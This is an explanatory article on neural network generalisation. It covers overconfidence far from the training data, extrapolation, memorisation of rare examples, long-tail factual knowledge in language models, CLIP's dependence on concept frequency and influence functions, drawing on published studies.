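Along a ray, a ReLU network's logits eventually become linear in distance, and so does the gap between them. If the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, it reaches 5 after ten units, which gives a confidence of 99.3%, and 10 after twenty units, which gives 99.995%.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input moves outward along almost every ray. The proof requires only that no two classes have logits with the same slopes in any region, a condition that is unlikely to fail by chance. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make a classifier less confident, slows the rise, but confidence still approaches 100%.

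They also prove the opposite for Gaussian machines with K classes and no bias. The confidence is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ 2σ² log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With ten classes, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% beyond 3.7 widths.

The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a ray soon leaves the permitted range. Hein and colleagues tested image classifiers by multiplying images of random noise by increasing factors until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they clipped the pixels back to the permitted range, almost all the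 images still received more than 95% confidence.

Without scaling, the results are less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on its own test photographs, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed noise. The last two figures are lower than the first but still much too high for images that belong to none of the ten classes.

Hein and colleagues then trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images and on the most confidently classified images they could find near each one. This lowered the CIFAR-10 network's confidence to 10.0% on noise and 26.3% on house numbers. But it had little effect on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, where confidence stayed at 76.4%.

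### Reversion to the best constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports that confidence often falls as inputs become less familiar. On eight datasets, predictions moved towards the best constant guess, the output that minimises average training loss without looking at the input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training set, such as 60% cats and 40% dogs. For a model trained on squared error, it is the average label.

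The shifts included drawings in place of photographs, blurred faces, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other users. To measure how far each test set had shifted, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The OOD score is the average probability that this classifier assigns to "test set" on the test inputs. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Predictions tended to be closer to the constant on test sets with higher scores.

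Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the score. A test set of only black cats would be easy to distinguish from a training set with cats of every colour, even if a network trained on that set classified black cats perfectly. For the product reviews, they kept only the test examples that the network had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the average towards the constant.

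A network's output may approach a constant on unfamiliar inputs because their features shrink from layer to layer. Training inputs produce internal values that lie mostly along the few directions the next layer's weights respond to. Suppose a layer responds strongly to its first input and hardly at all to its second. A training example with values (1, 0) passes at full strength, but an unfamiliar one with values (0.2, 0.98), which has the same length, passes at about a fifth of that. After several such layers, little of the input's effect remains, and the bias terms largely determine the output. In the trained networks studied, the output produced by the biases alone was close to the best constant guess.

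Far from the training data, the signal in a neural network can fade because it doesn't line up with the learned weights. The output of a Gaussian kernel machine also returns to its bias there, but the cause is distance from the training data. Two inputs that are equally far from that data can differ greatly in how well their signals line up with a network's weights.

Adversarially altered digits were an exception. They produced larger features than the originals and predictions further from the constant, perhaps because searching for changes that cause errors tends to find ones that align with the weights. Another exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when Kang and colleagues added scattered bright and dark pixels, which made it predict higher ages. They suspect that the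 network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The constant output can be a useful fallback if the loss makes it cautious. In one experiment, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer scored −4 and abstaining scored 0. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same class scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network trained to predict these scores abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier kept choosing a class because it had no option to abstain.

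### Scaling an image or changing its style

Hein and colleagues found that confidence rises far from the training data, while Kang and colleagues found that it usually falls. Both findings can be true of the same network because the two groups moved the inputs in different ways.

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by ten multiplies all the logits by ten. For example, a photograph might produce a logit gap of 5 in a two-class network, which gives a confidence of 99.3%. A drawing of the same object might align poorly with the weights and produce a gap of only 0.5, which gives 62%. Multiplying the drawing's pixel values by ten raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, because scaling changes the input's size without changing how well it aligns with the weights. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis limits inputs to a length of at most 1, so it excludes large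 scaling factors.

Rocha and colleagues offer another explanation for the difference. They claim divergence only for networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs without normalisation, and point out that softmax probabilities can't exceed 1. But the logit gap can still grow without limit, and then the probabilities approach 0 and 1, not the class proportions. Normalisation doesn't explain the shrinking features either, because Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without it.

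To predict the output, we therefore need to know the direction of the shift and how the network's weights act on it, as well as the input's distance from the training data.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. It turns both (1, 2, 6) and (10, 20, 60) into (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), so scaling the input further has almost no effect once the values are large enough to make the biases negligible.

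After normalisation, the squares of m values always add up to m. The later layers of a network with fixed weights therefore receive inputs from a bounded region and produce bounded outputs. This argument doesn't establish how large the bound is, or whether some training runs could make it enormous. Ziomek and colleagues use the NTK to prove that an infinitely wide network without layer normalisation has a training set for which the output, averaged over random starting weights, grows without bound. They also prove that with at least one normalised layer, every training set gives a finite bound, which depends on the data and the kernel.

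The NTK of an ordinary ReLU network grows with the size of its inputs, so a weighted sum of its values can grow too. Normalisation bounds the kernel by a constant but doesn't make it local like a Gaussian kernel, because the normalised kernel levels off as the input grows and needn't fall to zero.

Ziomek and colleagues tested the idea on proteins. They trained networks to predict a structural measurement using proteins with a small surface area, then tested them on proteins with a larger one. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

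| Model | R² on small proteins | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network with layer normalisation | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without it | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (a set of decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions. Bounded outputs can't fully explain this, because decision trees also have bounded outputs, since each leaf predicts a fixed number, and XGBoost did worst.

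A bounded prediction can also be badly wrong. When Ziomek and colleagues trained the same networks on a straight line, the ordinary network continued it correctly, but the normalised ones levelled off.

### Many functions fit the same window

Why not let the data decide which continuation is right? A polynomial provides a simple reason. The degree-9 Taylor polynomial for the sine is

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

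The degree-9 Taylor polynomial of sin(x) around 0 stays within 0.007 of sin(x) between −π and π, but it reaches 11.9 at 2π and almost 800 at 3π, where sin(x) is 0. Someone who saw only noisy values from between −π and π could reasonably choose either function.

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a limit on how well any method can distinguish two such functions. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between them on the window, n the number of examples and σ now the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two functions, the chance of identifying it correctly is at most

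Φ(√n ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.00145 if the inputs are evenly spread. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Reaching 95% takes at least 51,000 examples.

Without noise, the limit disappears, and the data determine which of the two functions is right. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on noise-free values of the sine, so the theorem doesn't explain why the networks failed. The networks used tanh units, which level off. The researchers measured the error between π and 3π as a percentage of the average size of the true values.

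| Model | Error with x as input | Error with sin x and cos x as inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 155.9% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% |

Always predicting zero would score 100% on this measure, and continuing the line of slope −1 from π would score 493%. When trained on the polynomial, the networks made much the same predictions as before and were wrong about both functions.

The Fourier coordinates sin x and cos x place every x on a circle. Values between π and 3π therefore fall on the same circle as the training data, and the network only has to interpolate between training points. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the first coordinate, sin x, is the answer itself. But it shows that the network did better because the researchers built the assumption that the data are periodic into its inputs.

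Earlier training can also supply such an assumption. TimesFM, a forecasting model pre-trained on many time series, continued the sine with an error of only 8.9%, but it also predicted a sine wave when its data came from the polynomial.

Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on examples held back from the training window, does not reliably choose the right assumption. Over 300 trials, it chose Fourier coordinates over polynomials and raw inputs 81% of the time. Testing on a narrow strip just outside the window chose them every time, but this requires labelled data from beyond the training range. In another experiment, coordinates with a 10% error in the frequency had a lower error than the exact coordinates inside the window, but an error about 30 times as large outside it.

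A model can extrapolate badly even when its inputs are in the right coordinates. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star, and the relationship is linear in the logarithms of these quantities. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets with small orbits and tested them on 481 with larger ones. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.8%, while a neural network with the same inputs had an error of 60.9%.

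An image experiment suggests that the adjustment needn't always reproduce the exact law behind the data. A network learned to detect tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. The probability that it scored a random tumour image above a random normal one was 0.998 on new images from those hospitals, but 0.754 on images from another hospital, which stained its samples differently. A correction based on how the dyes absorb light raised the second figure to 0.984. Standardising each image's colour channels, without any model of the dyes, raised it to 0.987.

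### Is every new image an extrapolation?

Some researchers say a model extrapolates when an input lies outside the convex hull of its training points. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses this definition and argues that in more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull, even when they come from the training distribution.

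A rough calculation shows why a new example with many measurements will probably fall outside the convex hull of the training data. Suppose each example consists of d independent, evenly spread measurements. To be inside the hull, a new example must fall within the range of the n training values on every measurement. The chance of this is (n − 1)/(n + 1) for one measurement and ((n − 1)/(n + 1))^d for all d, which is about two in a billion for 1,000 training examples and 10,000 measurements. The chance of being inside the hull is even smaller, because the hull occupies only part of the box formed by these ranges.

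Pixels in real images aren't independent, but Balestriero and colleagues reported that new images in standard datasets still fell outside the convex hull of the training images. They found the same when they used networks' internal features instead of pixels. They concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

The circle of Fourier coordinates is another example, in two dimensions. A straight line between two points on a circle runs inside it, so every new point on the circle is outside the hull of the training points. If the training points are close together, though, predicting the value between two neighbours is easy. Aguilar and colleagues call this interpolation, but under the hull definition it is extrapolation.

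The hull definition can also miss inputs that are unlike the training data. The average of a cat photograph and a dog photograph is inside the hull, but it resembles neither animal and may be unlike anything in the training distribution. Xu and colleagues avoid both problems by defining extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, roughly the region where training inputs can occur. Under this definition, predicting on a new cat photograph from the same source is not extrapolation. However, we can't observe the support directly, whereas we can compute the hull from the training set.

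The result about hulls therefore doesn't refute Chollet's view that deep networks interpolate, because he means interpolation along a learned surface. But it rules out a simple version of the common-cause claim, in which networks make errors on inputs because they fall outside the hull, since if almost every test image is outside, so are the ones the network classifies correctly.

### The error of kernel regression after a shift

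In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, also from 2021, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan derived a measure of shift for kernel regression that takes the learner into account.

The target function is a weighted sum of the kernel's eigenfunctions φᵢ, which for rotation-invariant kernels on random bit strings are the parities. With limited data, the machine learns only part of each component. Let rᵢ be the average amount of component i that it fails to learn. Leaving aside variation between training sets, which adds a second term, the expected squared error on the test distribution is

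Σ rᵢ rⱼ Oᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j, including i = j, and Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs. If the test and training distributions are the same, Oᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the error is the sum of the squared rᵢ. After a shift, the missing parts can reinforce or cancel one another.

Suppose bits are written as +1 and −1, and the machine's learned function is missing the terms 0.1x₂ and 0.3x₁x₂. On the training distribution, where all strings are equally likely, the mean squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If the first bit of every test string is +1, then x₁x₂ equals x₂ and the error rises to (0.1 + 0.3)² = 0.16. If the first bit is always −1, then x₁x₂ equals −x₂, so the missing terms partly cancel and the error falls to (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

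Both test sets contain only strings that were common in training, and on average they are equally close to the training examples, so distance can't explain why one shift raises the error and the other lowers it. Canatar and colleagues also found that a mismatch between training and test data can improve performance. Their derivation uses a method from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but its predictions agreed with simulations of kernel regression and wide neural networks.

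The formula requires the target function's values on the test inputs. It can predict how large the error will be if the sine continues beyond π, or if the polynomial does, but not which continuation is right.

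## Rare inputs and how often they appear in training data

Rare inputs come from the training distribution, so distribution shift can't explain a classifier's errors on them. If locality explains these errors, adding photographs of a rare cat breed such as the Sphynx to the training data should improve accuracy on Sphynx cats and on little else.

### Why it pays to fit an example seen only once

Neural networks usually fit their training data almost perfectly, including highly unusual images and wrong labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason why an accurate learner might have to fit such examples, although doing so used to look like a fault.

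In his model, the inputs fall into N subtypes, such as breeds of cat or dog seen from particular angles, and all members of a subtype share a label. The learner doesn't know how common any particular subtype is. A training example is a singleton if it is the only one of its subtype in the training set. Feldman proves that for every learner

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons it gets wrong)

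where, for n training examples,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a subtype and E averages over the frequencies a subtype might have. A subtype of frequency α appears exactly once in n training examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subtypes that appeared once. A learner that mislabels the one example of such a subtype will also mislabel future members of that subtype, which appear with average frequency τ₁.

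Suppose half of all photographs belong to 500 unusual subtypes and the other half to 50,000 oddities. Each subtype is a cat or a dog at random, and the training set has 1,000 photographs.

| Kind of subtype | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Share of new photographs from the singletons' subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 1 in 1,000 | 184 | 18.4% |
| Oddity | 1 in 100,000 | 495 | 0.5% |

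The best possible learner is wrong about 34% of the time, because most new photographs belong to subtypes it has never seen. A learner that also guesses on the singletons is wrong about 43% of the time. Almost all of that increase comes from the 184 unusual subtypes, and ignoring the oddities would raise the error rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. But a learner that has seen one photograph of each can't tell the unusual subtypes from the oddities, so it has to fit all the singletons.

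The result depends on having many subtypes with a frequency near 1/n. If ten common subtypes replaced the 500 unusual ones, almost all the singletons would be oddities and fitting them would hardly matter. Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subtypes and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and each one the learner gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error. For ten equally common classes, a learner that does no better than chance on singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of 15%.

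Even when some labels are wrong, the best policy is to fit the label on a subtype's only training example, as long as that label is more likely to be right than any other. The benefit shrinks as the gap in probability between that label and the next most likely one narrows. In a subtype with many examples, the other examples show when a label is wrong, so the case for fitting it no longer holds.

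### Where locality enters

So far the model has treated all members of a subtype as a single point that can recur exactly, but real photographs almost never recur. A learner could fit the training set by changing its predictions only on the training images, and this would not change its accuracy on new images.

To rule this out, Feldman assumes what he calls subpopulation coupling, meaning that the learner's prediction on a training example resembles its prediction on a random member of the same subtype. If the two sets of prediction probabilities differ by at most 1 − λ₁, the error added by each unfitted singleton becomes λ₁τ₁. Nearest neighbours meets the condition with λ₁ = 1 if every member of a subtype is closer to all other members than to any point outside the subtype. Feldman also proves a version for linear classifiers when there are far more dimensions than examples and different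 subtypes are nearly at right angles. For deep networks he argues only by analogy, from the finding that their last hidden layer behaves somewhat like both nearest neighbours and a linear classifier.

Coupling concerns how an example affects predictions within its own subtype. Fitting a singleton requires memorisation only if examples from other subtypes also provide little information about its label. Under both conditions, a learner gains information from each example about that example's subtype and hardly anything else. This is a form of locality defined by shared subtype instead of small distance.

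Parity shows how the second condition can fail. Given enough training strings, Gaussian elimination can find the rule. The rule then predicts the label of every remaining training string, so those labels don't have to be memorised separately.

Feldman notes that subtypes don't have to match human categories, because they depend on the representation the learner uses. This makes the theory flexible but hard to test directly, since nobody can list the subtypes in a set of photographs and count them.

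### Memorised photographs and the images they help

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a way round this by measuring individual images. They define the memorisation of a training example as

P(network labels it correctly when trained with it) − P(network labels it correctly when trained without it)

and the influence of a training image on a test image as the same difference for the test image's label. If 95% of networks label a picture of a bee correctly after seeing it in training, but only 15% do so otherwise, its memorisation score is 0.80. The average score over the training set is approximately the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy.

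Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100. For each image, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. Using the same networks for every image avoided retraining without each image in turn, which would take millions of runs. They did the same with the handwritten digits, and trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

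About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random, even though the highly memorised images included mislabelled and ambiguous ones.

They then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points.

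| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 35 | 33 (0.33% of test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Most of the image pairs look alike to a person. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same session, an artifact of how people collected the data. But more than 80% of pairs had an influence below that, and these mostly came from different sources.

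The best evidence for locality comes from Feldman and Zhang, who removed the influential CIFAR-100 training images, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 points, of which the 888 images accounted for 2.38 and the other 91% of the test set for only 0.16. This is what the common-cause claim predicts for rare inputs.

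However, the search could only find large effects of a single training image on a single test image. A training image that helped slightly with thousands of test images would not reach the threshold for any of them. For 97% of ImageNet's test images, including most of those the network classifies correctly, no single training image reaches that threshold. The long-tail theory explains a small final gain in a network's accuracy, but most of the accuracy comes from something more widely shared among images.

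Distances measured in a trained network's feature space can hide isolated training examples. Feldman and Zhang took the internal features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Training on the full dataset had already moved the odd images close to the rest of their class, so the last layer could classify them even when they were left out of its training subset. A strange bee may therefore look like an ordinary bee in feature space, but only because the features were learned with its label.

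Similar results exist for language. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts such studies as corroboration, but cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings generalise to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine memorised rare examples. If so, one photograph of a rare animal could help beyond its own subtype, with combinations that appear in no training image.

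If classifying rare subtypes depends on memorisation, limiting memorisation should lower accuracy most on those subtypes. Differential privacy limits memorisation by bounding how much any one training example can affect the trained model. Feldman cites a comparison in which it lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits but from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Feldman also cites work in which it lowered accuracy more for the less common groups in a dataset than for the common ones.

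### Facts that few documents mention

A language model's training data contains some facts thousands of times and others once. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions, for several families of models whose training data is public. For the question of where Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mention both Dante and Florence.

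The largest model, BLOOM-176B, has 176 billion weights. It answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. For a question about Dante's birthplace, a relevant document is one that mentions both Dante and Florence. Counting all documents that mention Dante, or all that mention Florence, explained much less of the accuracy. Among questions where the two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count correlated with accuracy, so text about Dante in general apparently doesn't help much with his birthplace.

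Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are simply harder by comparing human accuracy on a second set of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the background text in front of them. The comparison shows that these questions are easy to answer with the text at hand, but they could still be harder to answer from memory.

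The retraining experiment is more convincing. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the documents relevant to them and trained the model again. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but there was little difference on those that had had few, because the first model was already poor at them. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, which would weaken any model somewhat, though the researchers compared the two models only on the affected questions. The count of relevant documents is also rough. In a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

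A language model's low score on facts missing from its training data would not show whether the model is local. Dante's birthplace, for example, is an arbitrary fact, so any learner would need a document that states or implies it, however much it had read about other poets.

The slow rise in accuracy from 10 relevant documents to 10,000 is evidence against the simplest local account, in which the model works like a nearest-neighbour method. A nearest-neighbour method that stored every document would need only one relevant document, but BLOOM had ten and still failed three times out of four. Model size also affected accuracy when the training data was the same. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million weights. Something other than the number of nearby examples must therefore determine how much of a document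 a model retains. One likely reason these models retain so little from a few documents is that they see most documents only once during training, whereas image classifiers go through their training set many times.

Giving a model the relevant text along with the question removes most of its difficulty with rare facts. When Kandpal and colleagues supplied the right Wikipedia paragraph, the model was most accurate on the rarest questions, as people were. Supplying three paragraphs from an ordinary search engine also greatly reduced the gap in accuracy between rare and common questions. A model can therefore read and use a rare fact that it can't recall, so its difficulty is mostly in storing such facts.

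A more recent experiment supports this. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) again groups questions by the number of matching documents in the training data. Its system uses one agent to retrieve a document from that data, a second to check that it is relevant and a third to answer. The improvement was large on questions with only a few matching documents, even though the model had already trained on the retrieved text.

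Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the trend across model sizes that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (Their introduction mentions 10^15 as an example.) The trend line fitted well, with an R² of 0.98, but the extrapolation assumed that only model size would change. BLOOM dates from 2022, so the figure is best read as describing models of that generation. Collecting more web text wouldn't obviously have helped either, because facts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. When questions were ranked by document count in each of five collections, the correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97.

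### Rare concepts in pictures

CLIP is a neural network trained on pictures and captions from the web. It turns each picture and caption into a list of numbers, and training adjusts its weights until matching pairs have similar lists. To classify a new photograph, CLIP compares its list with those of captions such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the caption with the most similar list. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because it requires no labelled examples for the task.

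Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how often 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets appear in training data. For each concept, they counted the training examples in which the caption mentions it and an image-tagging model also detects it in the image. The study covered five training datasets, 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models.

Average performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each tenfold increase in examples added about the same amount. If that amount were 10 percentage points, going from 30% to 60% accuracy would take a thousand times as many examples. The pattern held for classification, matching pictures to captions, and the quality ratings of generated pictures. Models also did badly on a new test of concepts that are rare in the training data.

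Rare concepts differ from common ones in more than frequency. Many of the rare concepts in such tests are bird species or aircraft models, which are hard to tell apart however many examples there are. Averaging results over concepts with similar counts also hides how much individual concepts vary. Udandarao and colleagues found the same trend when they repeated the analysis on entirely synthetic training data, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of web images explains it.

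A roughly straight-line fall in error against the logarithm of the number of relevant training examples doesn't show that a classifier is local. Nearest neighbours on high-dimensional data might produce such a trend. If their error fell by a fifth with every tenfold increase in examples, it would go from 70% to 56%, 45% and 36%, which is hard to distinguish from a straight line when the measurements are noisy. But trained networks have error curves of this general form too, even on tasks where they beat their corresponding kernels by a wide margin.

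### Improbable answers

Some inputs are rare because their correct answers are rare. A shift cipher moves each letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and decoding moves it back. The procedure is the same whether the message is a sensible sentence or a string of unrelated words. But *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-4 decoded such messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words.

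R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had predicted this kind of result in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). A language model first learns to predict the next word of a text, so they expected it to favour probable text even where probability is irrelevant. Bayes' rule expresses the idea:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

If decoding were perfect, the letters would rule out every wrong answer, and each answer's probability as an English sentence wouldn't matter. That probability does matter when decoding is a little unreliable. Suppose the letters favour the correct but odd answer by 20 to 1, while an ordinary sentence that differs in one word is 100 times as probable in English. Together, these odds favour the ordinary sentence by 5 to 1.

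The model's answers are biased towards common text on every input, whether or not similar ciphers appeared in training. This bias is a different mechanism from locality. A local learner does badly on an improbable answer because it has few examples nearby.

The same group also compared a common version of a task, shifting letters by 13 places (a familiar internet convention), with a rare version, shifting them by 12. A system that had learned the general rule would do equally well on both. Earlier language models often did much worse on the rare version, which suggests that they relied more on nearby training examples than on the general rule.

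In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. Most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared. The model scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters.

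The gap between common and rare versions of a task reappeared on harder material. When given lists of words that all begin with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a highly probable sentence, but did worse on 12 when the answer was less probable. It also wrote far more intermediate text for acronyms made from second letters than for ordinary ones, even though it got nearly all of both right. Its accuracy on the cipher still depended on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

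These figures are two years old, and several generations of reasoning models have followed o1, but the pattern of the change carries over. Training on reasoning helped more with rare tasks than with improbable answers, which would be surprising if the same shortage of nearby examples caused both problems. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid the problem with improbable answers by running code for steps such as shifting letters, since the code's output doesn't depend on how likely the result is as English.

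### Removing test-like images from CLIP's training data

The number of training examples of a concept doesn't measure how similar they are to the test images. A network might do well on common concepts merely because a larger set of examples is more likely to contain a near-duplicate of each test image. A direct test is to remove the near-duplicates from the training data and retrain the network.

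CLIP does well on sketches and other unusual versions of ImageNet's categories, where networks trained only on ImageNet do badly. CLIP's training data contains many sketches, so its advantage could come from having trained on similar images. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). Using the features of a trained CLIP model to measure similarity, they removed images from the training data until the rest was no closer to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images are. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so closeness to individual training images doesn't explain most of CLIP's advantage.

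Removing more images lowers performance further. Udandarao and colleagues used the same group's method to delete the 50 million images most similar to their test sets from a collection of 200 million, and confirmed that this changes performance drastically. Models still did better on common concepts than on rare ones, however, so examples less similar to the test images must also contribute.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed whole styles from the training data, building one set of only natural photographs and another of only renditions, such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on photographs alone did much worse on renditions than models trained on a mixture. A good part of CLIP's apparent ability to recognise drawings came from the drawings in its training data.

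Both results fit a learner that generalises across a wide region but needs some data inside it. A nearest-neighbour rule in CLIP's feature space would have shown a larger drop in performance in the first experiment. The drop in the second would have been smaller for a network that had learned to recognise dogs in any style. A kernel machine with a very wide kernel could produce similar results, but a kernel chosen in advance would need to have the similarities between drawings and photographs built in, whereas the network learned them from pictures and captions.

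### Which documents shape an answer

Language models are too large for anyone to retrain thousands of times. An influence function estimates what retraining would do. Up to sign and scale, the effect of a training document z on an output f(x) is

∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where L(z) is the loss on the document and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Without H⁻¹, this is just the inner product of two gradients, the same quantity that appears in the tangent kernel. H⁻¹ reduces the importance of directions in which the training data already pins the weights down. Influence is thus a form of similarity in gradient space, measured at the end of training, whereas the path kernel adds it up over the whole course.

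Roger Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For smaller models, the most influential passages tended to share words with the prompt and answer. For larger ones, the passages were more often related by theme, and some were in another language. Those passages would be far from the prompt and answer by any count of shared words. However, a passage's influence dropped to almost nothing if it contained the key phrases in reverse order, so a sentence that names a person and then their office had little influence on the answer to a question that names the office first.

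*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Laura Ruis and colleagues, compares factual questions with simple mathematical problems on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. The answer often appeared in the most influential training documents for the factual questions, but usually not for the mathematical problems. The influential documents for the mathematical problems tended to show how to solve them, with formulas or code, and the same documents were often influential for different problems of the same type. The factual results resemble the lookup that Kandpal and colleagues measured. On the mathematical problems, the models seem to have learned a method from the documents and applied it to new numbers.

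Like Domingos's formula, a ranking of the documents behind an answer exists for any network trained by gradient descent, including one that has learned a general rule, so the ranking alone does not show that the models are local. Testing for locality requires checking whether the top documents resemble the question in a way that could be specified beforehand, and the result differs between facts and procedures.

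Influence estimates are also uncertain. Feldman and Zhang observe that a well-known way of computing influence functions for deep networks depends on training having reached an optimum, so they trained thousands of networks instead. They also tried a method that takes less compute by using only the last layer, but its estimates were much worse. For large language models, researchers have to approximate the Hessian H heavily and can check the result against retraining only in small cases.

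### Chollet's categories and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet replaced his earlier contrast between local and wider generalisation with a scale. Local generalisation means handling new inputs for a task the system has trained on, such as new photographs of cats. Broad generalisation means handling a range of related tasks, including situations the developers didn't foresee. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The scale is based on how unfamiliar a task is to the system and its developers, not on the distance between inputs.

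Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers to old puzzles shouldn't help.

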